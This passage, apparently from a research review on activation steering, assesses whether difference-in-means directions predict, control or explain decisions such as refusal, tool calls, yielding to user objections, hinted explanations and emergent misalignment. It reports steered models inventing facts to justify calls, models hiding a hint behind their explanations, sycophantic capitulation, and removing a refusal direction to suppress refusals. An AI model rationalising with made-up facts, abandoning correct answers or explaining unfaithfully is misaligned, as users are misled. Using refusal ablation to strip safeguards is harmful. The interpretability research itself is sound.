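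The subspaces were also trained, so Tanyel and Ayvaz's warning applies. If one trained direction can have a larger effect than the entire activation, a few trained dimensions may be enough to flip a judgement that the model normally spreads over many more. It is therefore safer to treat the result as an estimate of how many dimensions are enough to control the prediction than of how many the model normally uses. Comparing the effect of each subspace with that of swapping the entire activation would show how much of the effect the model itself produces.

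The limit of five here and the five dimensions of the refusal cones measure different things. A cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that each work alone, while Cho and colleagues search for the number of directions that work best together. In the example at the start of this section, two perpendicular directions each pass both tests, but one dimension is enough to control the decision.

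For tool calls, a researcher could swap subspaces of increasing size between requests that lead to a call and requests that the model answers directly. If swapping one dimension had nearly as much effect as swapping the entire activation, but no more, that would support a one-dimensional account much better than removing and adding the direction can.

### One handle or one mechanism

The "single direction" in the refusal study's title now holds only as a claim that at least one such direction exists. In each of the 13 models, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that sharply reduced refusals when they removed it and caused refusals when they added it. No later finding contradicts this. The result was not guaranteed, because the behaviour might have been too scattered for any one direction to control.

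Such a direction can be used to control the decision, but this doesn't show that a single mechanism produces it. That would require the model's ordinary refusals to depend on one internal quantity. A model could combine several signals, repeat them across layers, or use different ones for different requests, and still have one direction that overrides them all. It is therefore more accurate to call the vector *a* refusal direction, or *a* tool-call direction, than *the* direction behind the choice.

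## Tests on decisions other than refusal

Refusal is a favourable case for difference-in-means directions. Developers train chat models to refuse, most refusals open with one of a few stock phrases, and in many models a single vector can be used to induce refusals or nearly eliminate them. Researchers have since applied the method to decisions that lack some of these advantages, such as whether to call a tool, whether to give way when a user objects, and whether to cooperate in a game. Their results range from almost complete control to no measurable effect.

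### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models that write out their reasoning before they act. They grouped requests by whether the model called a tool, not by whether the request needed one, and recorded activations just before the first token of reasoning. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether a tool call would follow, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three of them.

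The probe may have detected a property of the request rather than a decision. One of the two benchmarks, BFCL, mixes requests that the listed tools can serve with requests they cannot, so a probe could score well there by detecting whether a tool fits. The prediction before the reasoning matched the prediction at the end only a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in some of the cases where the two differed.

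The researchers then added or subtracted the mean difference while the model read the prompt and wrote its reply. They tested each change on 100 held-out requests where the model normally made the decision they were trying to reverse. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the highest strength.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls stopped | Tool calls started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
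| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Adding a control vector for an unrelated choice, between "true" and "false" in a logic task, flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from the general disturbance of adding a vector.

The size of the edit is a bigger problem. The highest strength was 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL. If the study used the raw mean difference, as its formula indicates, a strength of 12 moves the activations by twelve times the distance between the two groups' averages. At strength 4, only 6–16% of Qwen's decisions flipped. A shift equal to the natural difference would presumably flip fewer, so that difference alone probably doesn't determine the decision in ordinary runs. The study also subtracted the vector instead of ablating it, so it did not test necessity in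 the usual way.

The written reasoning changed to fit the steered choice. Two other language models compared each steered reply with the unsteered one and sorted the change into one of six categories. They agreed on the category in 161 cases where the vector had caused a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model had invented facts, parameter values or user intentions that justified the call. In another 48, it had acknowledged an obstacle, such as missing information, and then dismissed it. The comparison was not blind to which reply was steered, which may have made the two models more likely to find rationalisation.

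Subtracting the vector more often produced hesitation. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally called the search tool after five sentences of reasoning. With the vector subtracted, it wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and ended with a request for more details.

On When2Call, adding the vector started calls in 62% of cases when Qwen reasoned first and in only 29% when it did not. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often justifies a choice the model had already encoded, but if it did only that, switching it off should have made little difference. The vector was present throughout the reasoning, and the reasoning may have helped to produce the new decision.

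### Turning the rate of tool calls up and down

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) treated tool use as a matter of degree. They gave five models a web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter, and ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model's first token would start a tool call. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation for the bottom-ranked questions from the average for the top-ranked ones. They then added this direction to the model's activations at a single layer.

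Subtracting twice this vector stopped tool calls in all five models. Adding twice the vector raised the call rate to 100% in four of them and from 7% to 82% in the fifth, a version of Qwen3-4B. But in Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, some of the extra calls named tools that did not exist, so the call rate overstates the rate of usable calls.

Chen and colleagues also tested the direction on six other tools, including translation, email and stock prices. Subtracting it lowered the probability of a call for all six, and for five of them the drop was larger than with a direction computed from that tool's own requests. Adding it to Qwen3-4B mostly did not change which tool the model chose. All the calls on factual questions went to web search, and 99% of those on arithmetic questions went to the calculator.

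The effect also depended on whether the model could answer from memory. Without steering, the model was almost equally likely to open with a call for famous and obscure subjects. With the vector added, the new calls were concentrated on questions about obscure subjects, which the model usually answered wrongly from memory. A vector that raised the opening token's score by a fixed amount would probably not produce this pattern. With a real search engine connected, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on such questions rose from 29% to 56%.

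Directional ablation, which sets the component to zero, was expected to lower the tool-call rate but raised it, from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma 4. The component is normally negative in both models, so zero is 2.1 standard deviations above its average in Qwen and 1.3 above it in Gemma. A researcher who ran only this standard test might have concluded that the direction suppresses tool calls. When Chen and colleagues instead fixed the component two standard deviations below its average, the rate fell to 1% in both models.

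Fixing the component at high values worked well in Gemma but not in Qwen, where fixing it three standard deviations above average gave a call rate of only 16%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed value erases differences between questions that the model still depends on. Addition may also have moved the activations further. Either way, fixing the component at values close to those that ordinary questions produce changed Qwen's call rate by about 15 percentage points, far less than addition did. The direction can strongly control Qwen's tool calls, but it probably only partly explains the calls Qwen ordinarily makes.

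### Which tool to call

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* tests whether a vector that switches a model from one tool to another does so just by raising the score of the new tool's name. For each of 15 tools, the researchers averaged activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. Subtracting the average for a weather tool from the average for a news tool, for example, gives a vector that should turn weather calls into news calls.

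When 0.7 times this difference was added once, at the last prompt token, eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote the target tool's full name for 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, they did so for at most 1%. Random vectors of the same length switched the choice of tool for at most three pairs.

To separate choosing a tool from promoting its name, the researchers built an "output direction" from the weights that convert the final residual stream into scores for the tools' names. At the last layer, adding this direction worked at least as well as adding the tool vector. When they removed the tool vector's component along the output direction, at most two of the 210 switches remained, so at this layer the tool vector did little more than promote a name. An edit at the last layer of the last prompt token affects only the first token of the reply, so it never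 switched a call from `get_weather` to `get_news`, whose names begin with the same token.

In the middle layers of the three models tested, 92–100% of the switches still occurred after the same removal, so the vector must affect the choice of tool there in some other way.

The evidence that these averages predict the model's choice is weaker. A text encoder that saw only the request identified the correct tool about as well as the activations did. The researchers therefore shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. In those cases, Gemma 3 4B's last-layer activations matched its answer for the order it was shown 172 times and its answer for the other order 75 times. Qwen 3 4B's activations matched each answer 76 times, so they seem to reflect what the request was about rather than which tool the model would pick.

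Another experiment comes closer to explaining ordinary choices. The researchers took two requests that led to different tools and copied only the part of the difference in activations that lay along the tool vector, which they had built from other requests. At layers where copying the entire difference had a clear effect, copying this part produced 30–84% of that effect. The experiment resembles a strict test of mediation because the size of the edit came from the model's own activations. The direction carries a substantial part, but not all, of what distinguishes the two requests at that position.

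### Giving way when a user objects

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user doubts it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction responsible for this behavior in eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models factual questions, then objected to the answers by simply doubting them, citing an authority, expressing distress, or appealing to what other people think.

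For each question on which a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes held firm, researchers subtracted the average activation before it held firm from the average before it switched. Comparing within each question keeps question difficulty out of the direction. They scored each direction on questions not used to compute it, and required an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a higher score than shuffled labels gave. Three models passed, all with at least 7 billion parameters.

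They then removed the direction at every layer in two of these models and in one that had failed.

| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Reversals before removal | Change after removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

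All three directions did clearly better than shuffled labels, but only the one in Qwen 7B had a clear effect. Removing it reduced reversals by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. The share of replies that didn't commit to an answer barely changed, so the model did not become noticeably more evasive.

Statistical significance did not predict the causal effect because a direction can beat shuffled labels while carrying only a little information about the outcome. An AUROC of 0.632 may be too high to be luck, but it is still a weak association. More data would make such an association easier to detect, but not stronger. The test also does not show whether the model uses the signal or the signal merely accompanies reversals.

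Aamir and Bin Adil argue that the strength of the probe predicts whether removal works. Three models are not enough to establish this, and the result for Qwen 1.5B is inconclusive because its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points. The Llama result rules out an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B, at least for this intervention. But Aamir and Bin Adil set the component to zero, and the tool-call experiments show that this can be misleading. If zero is close to the component's usual value before a reversal, removing the direction would change little even if the model used it.

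The contrast is also confounded by the type of objection. Each question appeared only once with each type, so a reversal and a firm answer to the same question always followed different types, and the direction could partly represent that difference. Directions computed separately within each type had positive cosine similarities with one another, which suggests that they share something more general, though some similarities in Qwen 7B were as low as 0.10. The study did not test adding the direction. Its results support weak prediction of reversals in several models and modest control over them in one.

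### Explaining an answer that a hint caused

A direction can also be almost perfectly readable but have almost no effect. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they mentioned it in fewer than 7% of their explanations.

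Eftekharizadeh kept the model's answer fixed and tested whether the model used the hint again when asked to explain that answer. Because the hint could name any of several options, the study extended the difference in means by estimating how each option shifted the activation and subtracting one option's shift from another's. The resulting directions predicted held-out differences in activation with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

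Eftekharizadeh ran two interventions, both at a single layer and token position. The first was a necessity test, which ablated the direction. The second was an interchange with a run in which the hint named a different wrong option. Each edit's score was how far it moved the model's next-token predictions at the start of the explanation, as a fraction of how far changing the hint itself would move them.

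In Qwen3-1.7B, neither the interchange nor erasing the component had a detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, the interchange had about 0.01% of the effect of changing the hint. The largest effect was in Llama-3.2 3B, where erasing the component had 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint. This was more than random vectors drawn to match the natural spread of activations produced, but directions fitted to shuffled hint labels reproduced 61–76% of the erasure effect. The direction failed the test because the rules set in advance required the controls to have reliably less than half its effect.

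Luo and colleagues found that shuffled directions can retain part of the real one, so this failure would be easier to interpret if we knew how similar the two directions were. In any case, 0.28% is a tiny effect. A fourth model, Llama-3.2 1B, passed the interchange test, but the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the shuffled one and twelve times as large as the random edit, which could explain the result.

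The choice of layer may explain why such readable directions had so little effect. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the hint was easiest to read, which was very early (layer 3 in Qwen3-1.7B, for example). Early activations still represent the words of the prompt quite literally, whether or not the model later uses them. Chen and colleagues found that adding their tool-call vector below layer 7 of Qwen3-4B had little effect, while layers 21 to 24 gave the strongest reliable control. Eftekharizadeh's edit also changed only one token position, so later tokens could still get the hint from the sentence that contained it. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these tests did not show that the explanation uses the hint, but did not rule it out.

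### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, steered this choice in Llama-3 8B with a mean-difference vector from layer 22. They measured the probability that the next word would be "Cooperate" rather than "Defect", so the results do not describe whole games played under steering.

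Without an edit, the model gave "Cooperate" a probability of 0.39. Setting the component along the vector to increasing values from −30 to +30, at the final token position of layer 22, steadily raised that probability from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent. Adding the vector at three layers also shifted the decision in both directions. At strength −5, it raised the probability of "Defect" from 0.607 to 0.995. Random vectors had effects with no consistent sign.

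This control is impressive, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not get the same vector when they repeated the calculation on three new sets of prompts. The new vectors were nearly identical to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.978) and almost perpendicular to the original. Setting the component along a new vector to +30 raised the probability of cooperation to at most 0.51. The researchers conclude that the original direction is special and that the calculation is sensitive to the prompts. If so, the difference in means is not a dependable way to find this direction, since the direction it produced from all three new sets has little effect.

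It is also doubtful that the vector represents cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos added it in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can safely catch a hare alone. The vector moved the model towards the hare, which is the less cooperative choice. The researchers reasonably cite this result as evidence that the vector does more than encode the word "Defect".

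The option labels strongly affect the models' choices in this task. Three larger models always cooperated under the original labels but in only 36–52% of rounds when the options were called "Circle" and "Square". In Llama-3 8B, a late internal shift towards cooperation also disappeared with the neutral labels. A general preference for cooperation would not explain this dependence on wording.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

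Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples contain harmful advice on one subject, the model may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It is measured as the share of answers that are harmful, whereas the other cases each involve a single either-or decision.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from a misaligned model's activations and used it to induce or reduce misalignment. They also reported that models trained on different harmful datasets gave similar vectors, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

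Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a different object, a subspace of a few directions, and found it before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 14B read identical replies after one system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and another that described the speaker as careful. The subspace captured the main differences between the two sets of activations. Nadaf then removed it at different stages:

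- When removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%.
- When removed from the activations after fine-tuning, as the model wrote its answers, about 36% of the misalignment disappeared.
- When removed from the updates to the model's weights, it made no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% in an unfiltered run.

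Adding the subspace to the original model, without any harmful training, raised misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%.

The failure of the third removal is consistent with the complete success of the first, because blocking updates along a subspace does not stop the model from using it. The original weights can already produce activations there, so training might only have to change when they do so. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, and Nadaf warns against treating them as the same operation in two places. After the first removal, the model no longer gave bad advice even on the subject it was trained on, so the edit may have blocked the trained behavior itself rather than its spread to other subjects.

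Directions from different fine-tuned models are not always similar. Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between directions from versions of Olmo trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between the medical direction and one from a version trained on insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its misalignment, but removing the insecure-code direction increased it.

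Format accounts for at least part of the mismatch. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, and in Qwen the directions from the two versions had a similarity of only 0.46. A direction found in one model may therefore control that model well without representing misalignment in general.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three versions of Qwen2.5 3B. They used the difference-in-means direction only to find the attention heads that contributed most to the shift along it, because the direction could also represent the content or style of the answers. They then replaced the outputs of five heads in each version with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the version with medical training, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the one with financial training and from 41.7% to 11.1%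 in the one trained on extreme sports. In each version, replacing these heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of ten random sets from the same layers. The test used only nine prompts, but it connects the behaviour to particular components, which adding or removing a direction cannot do.

### Where the method works

The three claims about a direction come apart in different ways across these decisions.

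| Decision | Does the direction predict the outcome? | Does it control the outcome? | Does it help explain ordinary runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | Yes | Yes, by addition | Probably only in part |
| Which tool to call | About as well as the request's text | Yes, by addition | Yes, in part |
| Giving way to an objection | Weakly | Slightly, in one of three models | Perhaps a little, in that model |
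| Explaining a hinted answer | It predicts the hint very well | Not established | Not established |
| Cooperating in a game | Not established | Yes, for one vector in one model | Not established |
| Broad misbehaviour | Not established | Yes, but not across all fine-tuned models | In part |

A direction controls the model's choice most strongly when the model expresses that choice in a standard form, such as the marker that opens a tool call, a tool's name or the word "Cooperate". Giving way has no standard form, because the model's old and new answers differ from question to question. A single vector would have to capture a general willingness to yield, which might be only one of several influences on whether the model gives way. Broad misbehaviour has no standard form either, but the fine-tuning may have given the model a general tendency to misbehave that one direction can capture.

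A standard form also makes it easier for an intervention to change the decision for a shallow reason, because raising the score of one token can be enough. The study of tool choice is the most informative of these studies partly because it measured how much of the effect came from raising a token's score. This accounted for nearly all of the effect at the last layer and almost none in the middle layers.

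How easily a direction can be read is a poor guide to its effect. The directions for the hint were the easiest to read but had almost no effect, while a direction from a much weaker probe modestly reduced reversals. It seems to matter more whether the activations come from a layer and position where the model is using the information.

These comparisons are rough because the studies used different models, intervention strengths and scoring rules. All of the studies intervened on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models now in use.

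## From average effects to one particular action

Suppose a model calls a tool for each of 100 requests, and removing the tool-call direction stops 80 of the calls. A user asking why the model searched the web for one particular question can't tell from this total whether that call is among the 80 that stopped or the 20 that didn't. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether something tends to cause an outcome from whether it did so in a particular case.

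### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl's work on causation supplies two quantities for single cases. Let X = 1 mean that the supposed cause is present and Y = 1 that the action happens, and let Y₀ and Y₁ be the outcomes without and with the cause. Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, define them as

probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

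probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

For tool calls, PN is the probability that a call would not have happened if the researcher had removed the direction. In the example it is 0.80. For requests the model answered directly, PS is the probability that it would have made a call if the researcher had added the direction. If adding it triggers calls on 60 of 100 such requests, PS is 0.60.

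A medical trial provides only two rates: p₁, how often the outcome occurs with the cause, and p₀, how often it occurs without it. Goyal and colleagues give the formulas that turn these rates into the two probabilities:

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁

PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

These formulas rest on two assumptions. The first is that nothing affects both the outcome and who receives the cause. The second is that the cause does not promote the outcome in some cases and prevent it in others. If the second assumption fails, the formulas give only lower bounds.

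Removing a direction can easily break that assumption. Suppose a model calls a tool for 100 of 200 requests. After the removal it calls a tool for 30, made up of 20 of the original 100 and 10 new ones. The call rate falls from 0.50 to 0.15, so the formula gives a PN of 0.70, although the removal stopped 80 of the original 100 calls, a share of 0.80. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 4, setting the component to zero raised the call rate from 37% to 90%. The formula would then give −1.4, which is useless as a lower bound.

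### Rerunning one prompt

With a language model, a researcher doesn't need these formulas, because they can rerun the request with the direction removed and see whether this particular call disappears. Goyal and colleagues point out the same advantage for simulated online communities, where a researcher can replay one conversation with an intervention switched on or off.

If the model always picks the most probable token, comparing the runs with and without the removal is simple. Many systems instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the second run could differ from the first by chance. Using the same random numbers in both runs prevents this. Suppose the probability of a call is 0.9 normally and 0.3 after the removal, and the software makes the call when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability. If the number is 0.5, the removal stops the call,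 but if it is 0.2, the model makes the call either way.

Even then, the answer can depend on how the software uses the random number. Another program might make the call when the number is above 1 minus the probability, which produces calls just as often. With a random number of 0.8, the removal stops the call in the first program but not in the second. The change in probability, from 0.9 to 0.3, is therefore worth reporting alongside the result of the rerun.

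Joshi and colleagues doubt that such experiments usually establish what would have happened in a single case. To establish that, they say, a researcher has to infer the hidden factors behind the original run, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. They argue that copying activations between runs does only the second of these steps, because the other two need a structural model, which specifies how the variables determine one another.

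This objection seems too strict for a question about an activation. The prompt, the weights and the random numbers fully determine the run, and the researcher has all of them. The network also defines how each activation affects the next. The objection is much stronger for a question about a concept, such as whether the model would have called the tool if it had judged that fresh information was unnecessary. Nobody has fully specified how that judgement relates to the activations, or what else should stay the same when it changes.

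Like any removal, a successful rerun shows what happens only for the chosen replacement value and this wording of the request. It also doesn't show what in the request gave the component its value.

### From a cause to a reason

The argument from a rerun to an explanation has three premises:

1. On this request, the component along the direction was higher than it usually is on requests that the model answers directly.
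2. When a researcher lowers the component to a value typical of direct answers, the model answers this request directly.
3. If an action would not have happened without some condition, and the condition was present, then the condition was a cause of the action.

Therefore, the high component was a cause of the call. A measurement supports premise 1, and the rerun supports premise 2 if the edit works through the model's ordinary computation. Premise 3 is a philosophical claim, and its main weakness is that it counts everything the call depended on as a cause, including the tool's presence in the prompt.

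The argument doesn't show that the component was the reason for the call, meaning something about the request or instructions that led the model to choose a call over a text reply. The component may be the decision itself. A lift stops at the third floor because the "stop at three" signal in its controller is on, and cutting that signal would prevent the stop. But someone who asks why the lift stopped probably wants to know who pressed the button. Likewise, if the refusal direction encodes the decision to refuse, saying "the model refused because the refusal direction was active" restates the fact that needs explaining.

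Defenders of the method can reply that finding the decision variable is progress. A lift engineer who has found the signal can follow the wire back to the button. Similarly, the direction gives a researcher a number to trace back through the model's layers to the parts of the prompt that raised or lowered it, and forward to the first token of the reply. It also makes further tests possible, such as the reply-inversion question for separating a decision from a judgement. This is a good reply, but it defends the direction as a starting point for an explanation, which is valuable only to the extent that the tracing succeeds.

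### Tracing a tool call

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026), Gong, Han and colleagues traced the choice between calling a tool and replying in text. They mainly used Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. With reasoning off, a tool call starts with a special marker, so the first token of the response reveals the decision.

The model was given programming tasks and a tool for writing files, and only the verb at the start of the request was changed. When asked to "write" a function, the model called the tool. When asked to "discuss" the function, it replied in text. The requests used five action verbs and five analysis verbs, and 500 pairs that produced this contrast were kept, 300 to compute the vector and 200 to test it.

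The researchers copied activations from the run on each action request into the run on its paired analysis request, one layer and position at a time, to find where the decision forms. Copying produced a tool call when done at the verb in early layers and at the last position of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, copying the activation at the last position produced a call on every test pair. The researchers used the mean difference between the two kinds of request at that layer and position as their tool-call vector.

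Adding the vector once, at that position, raised the call rate on analysis requests from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it lowered the rate on action requests from 100% to 0%. In a separate set of pairs, adding random vectors of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of analysis requests. Gong and colleagues describe the vector as necessary, but they subtracted a fixed amount instead of ablating the direction.

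The vector also worked outside the paired requests, though less reliably. In longer, more realistic customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding it produced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have written text. Subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, so for most calls this edit gives no evidence that the call depended on the vector.

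#### How the direction forms

The prompt surrounding a request includes role instructions, a description of the tool, and a format template for writing a tool call. Gong and colleagues deleted these parts in turn and measured the average probability of a call. Neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" and "process".

| Instructions around the request | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
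| All three parts | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| No tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The format template makes the model very likely to call a tool, even when a request asks only for discussion. The tool description makes that tendency depend on the request. With the full instructions, the model usually calls a tool when the request uses a neutral verb, but almost never when it uses an analysis verb. Gong and colleagues conclude that the instructions create a tendency to call, which analysis requests suppress and action requests mostly don't change.

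They looked for this suppression inside the model with transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of separate features. The difference along the vector grew sharply between layers 20 and 23, and MLPs accounted for 78% of the growth. Features that were more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as features that were more active on action requests, mostly by pushing activations away from a call. The first group contributed more in all seven models they tested, with ratios from 1.3 to 3.3.

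Deleting the output of five suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis requests from 3.0% to 25.5%. Deleting random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. The five features accounted for 9% of the difference along the vector, so most of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

Much of the mean difference here reflects the effect of analysis requests, so we shouldn't read it simply as a signal that action requests produce. The vector is computed as "action requests minus analysis requests", and subtraction alone can't show which group is responsible for the difference.

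However, the suppression account depends on the baseline. In another test, the model called the tool for 32.3% of tasks with no verb, 86.7% with a neutral verb, and 100% with an action verb. Action verbs therefore strongly promote calls relative to no verb, and "mostly leave alone" describes their effect only relative to a neutral verb.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs affect the decision through the vector. In each analysis request, they replaced the MLP outputs at layers 20 to 23 with those from its action partner, which raised the call rate from 3.0% to 95.0%. When they then restored only the original component along the vector at layer 24, the rate fell to 0.0%. When they instead restored everything except that component, the rate was 99.5%. This is strong evidence that the vector mediates the MLPs' effect, because all the values came from the model's own runs on the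 two requests.

#### How later layers read it

On action requests, three attention heads after layer 24 attended more to the format template and raised the score of the marker that opens a call. Adding the vector to an analysis request raised their contributions almost to the level seen on action requests. One head's contribution rose from 1.4 to 6.9, and its contribution on action requests was 7.0.

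A feature in layer 34's MLP responded to the boundaries of tool descriptions and also promoted the marker. Setting this feature alone to its value from the action request produced calls on 37.0% of analysis requests, compared with 6.5% for a control feature. The evidence for the heads is more mixed. One head appeared to contribute directly to the marker's score, but copying its output from action requests produced no new calls.

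#### What the tracing adds

The results explain a text reply more fully than "the tool-call direction was low" does. The user asked for discussion, which activated features that lowered the component along that direction, and later parts of the model then gave less support to the marker that opens a call. A call has a less intuitive explanation, which is that the developer's instructions made it likely and the user's request did little to suppress it. Much of the cause is therefore outside the user's words, and a researcher who studied only those would miss it.

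A further experiment suggests that the verb matters because of its relation to the tool. When the request used "review", the model called a file-writing tool 4% of the time and a review-submitting tool 100% of the time. When it used "write", the rates were 100% and 34%. The tool's ability to do what the user asks is therefore a much better candidate for a reason than the verb itself. But the experiment measured only calls, so it doesn't show that the vector tracks the fit between request and tool.

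The detailed account also comes from one model and from pairs that Gong and colleagues selected because the verb changed the outcome. They acknowledge that even though the vector works on other requests, this doesn't prove that those requests set it in the same way. The account is a hypothesis about a call in an ordinary conversation, and a researcher would have to test it on that call.

### Spare causes and background conditions

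Premise 3 lets us infer a cause only when removing a signal stops the action. If two signals are on and either is enough for a call, removing just one changes nothing, so neither passes the removal test, even though the call had a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a standard example is a victim hit by two fatal shots at once.

One solution is to test sets of conditions. Urbaniak and colleagues use a definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which the cause is the smallest set of conditions that would alter the outcome if changed. Here the two signals together are the cause, and each is part of it.

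A related measure, attributed to Chockler and Halpern, gives each condition a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other conditions that would have to change before this one made a difference. If either of two signals is enough on its own, each has a responsibility of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote where six votes are enough, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

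The voting example resembles what Gong and colleagues found on action requests. When they replaced the MLP outputs in these requests with those from the paired analysis requests, about three-quarters of the difference along the vector disappeared, but the model still made 93.0% of the calls. The component along the vector had started far above the level required for a call. So although adding the action requests' MLP outputs to analysis requests was enough to cause most calls, removing them from action requests stopped few.

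Backup signals create a different problem, which Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate with a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman. Neither change alone alters the outcome, even though her gender was clearly the cause and the bank never looked at her credit.

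Halpern's definition gives the right answer because it lets us hold other facts at their actual values. Alice did not in fact fail a credit check. If we keep that fixed and change only her gender, she gets the loan. Changing only her credit still leaves her rejected, whichever facts we hold fixed.

The same approach can deal with self-repair in a language model. Suppose signal A is on, and a backup signal B comes on only when A is off. The model calls a tool if either is on.

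| Experiment | A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 0 | Tool call |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | Tool call |
| A removed, B held at its original value | 0 | 0 | Direct answer |

The last experiment shows that A caused the call in the ordinary run. A researcher can run it by recording the later components' activations in the ordinary run and restoring them after removing the direction. Choosing which components to hold fixed is difficult because the number of possible sets doubles with every component. An exhaustive search became infeasible at 17 variables in Urbaniak and colleagues' benchmark. They propose sampling the sets and averaging the results, which works with more variables but can miss a rare set that matters. Holding too many components fixed can also block the route by which the direction normally affects the reply.

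Background conditions, like the fuel in a car, cause the opposite error because they pass the removal test without explaining the choice. For example, deleting Gong and colleagues' format template makes tool calls almost impossible, but the template was present both when the model called a tool for "write" and when it replied in text to "discuss".

Whether something is a background condition depends on the comparison. For example, the format template might be the whole explanation for why the model called a tool for a neutral request here but answered the same request in text in another application. An explanation of an action should therefore name the case it is being compared with, such as a different request or the same request under different instructions. A direction helps explain the difference only if the component along it differs between the two cases and setting that component in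 one case to its value from the other changes the action.

### Matching claims to evidence

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to keep researchers from claiming more than their experiments establish. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which has three levels: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing the first would have altered the second in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level.

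In their case study of steering, they describe what a researcher would need to go from controlling refusal or honesty with a vector to claiming that the model *represents* it there. They would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompt and that its effects are specific. Ideally, the researcher would also have a higher-level causal model that correctly predicts the effects of combining this intervention with others.

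By these criteria, Gong and colleagues' vector has some support beyond steering, because it transfers to new tools and its effects are consistent with a traced computation. But the researchers did not test combinations of interventions against a higher-level model.

The hierarchy is a useful check on wording, but it is hard to apply consistently. Seven language models classified the claims in Joshi and colleagues' survey and agreed only moderately on how strong each one was (0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The estimated share of claims that overreach also falls from 53.5% to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as convention.

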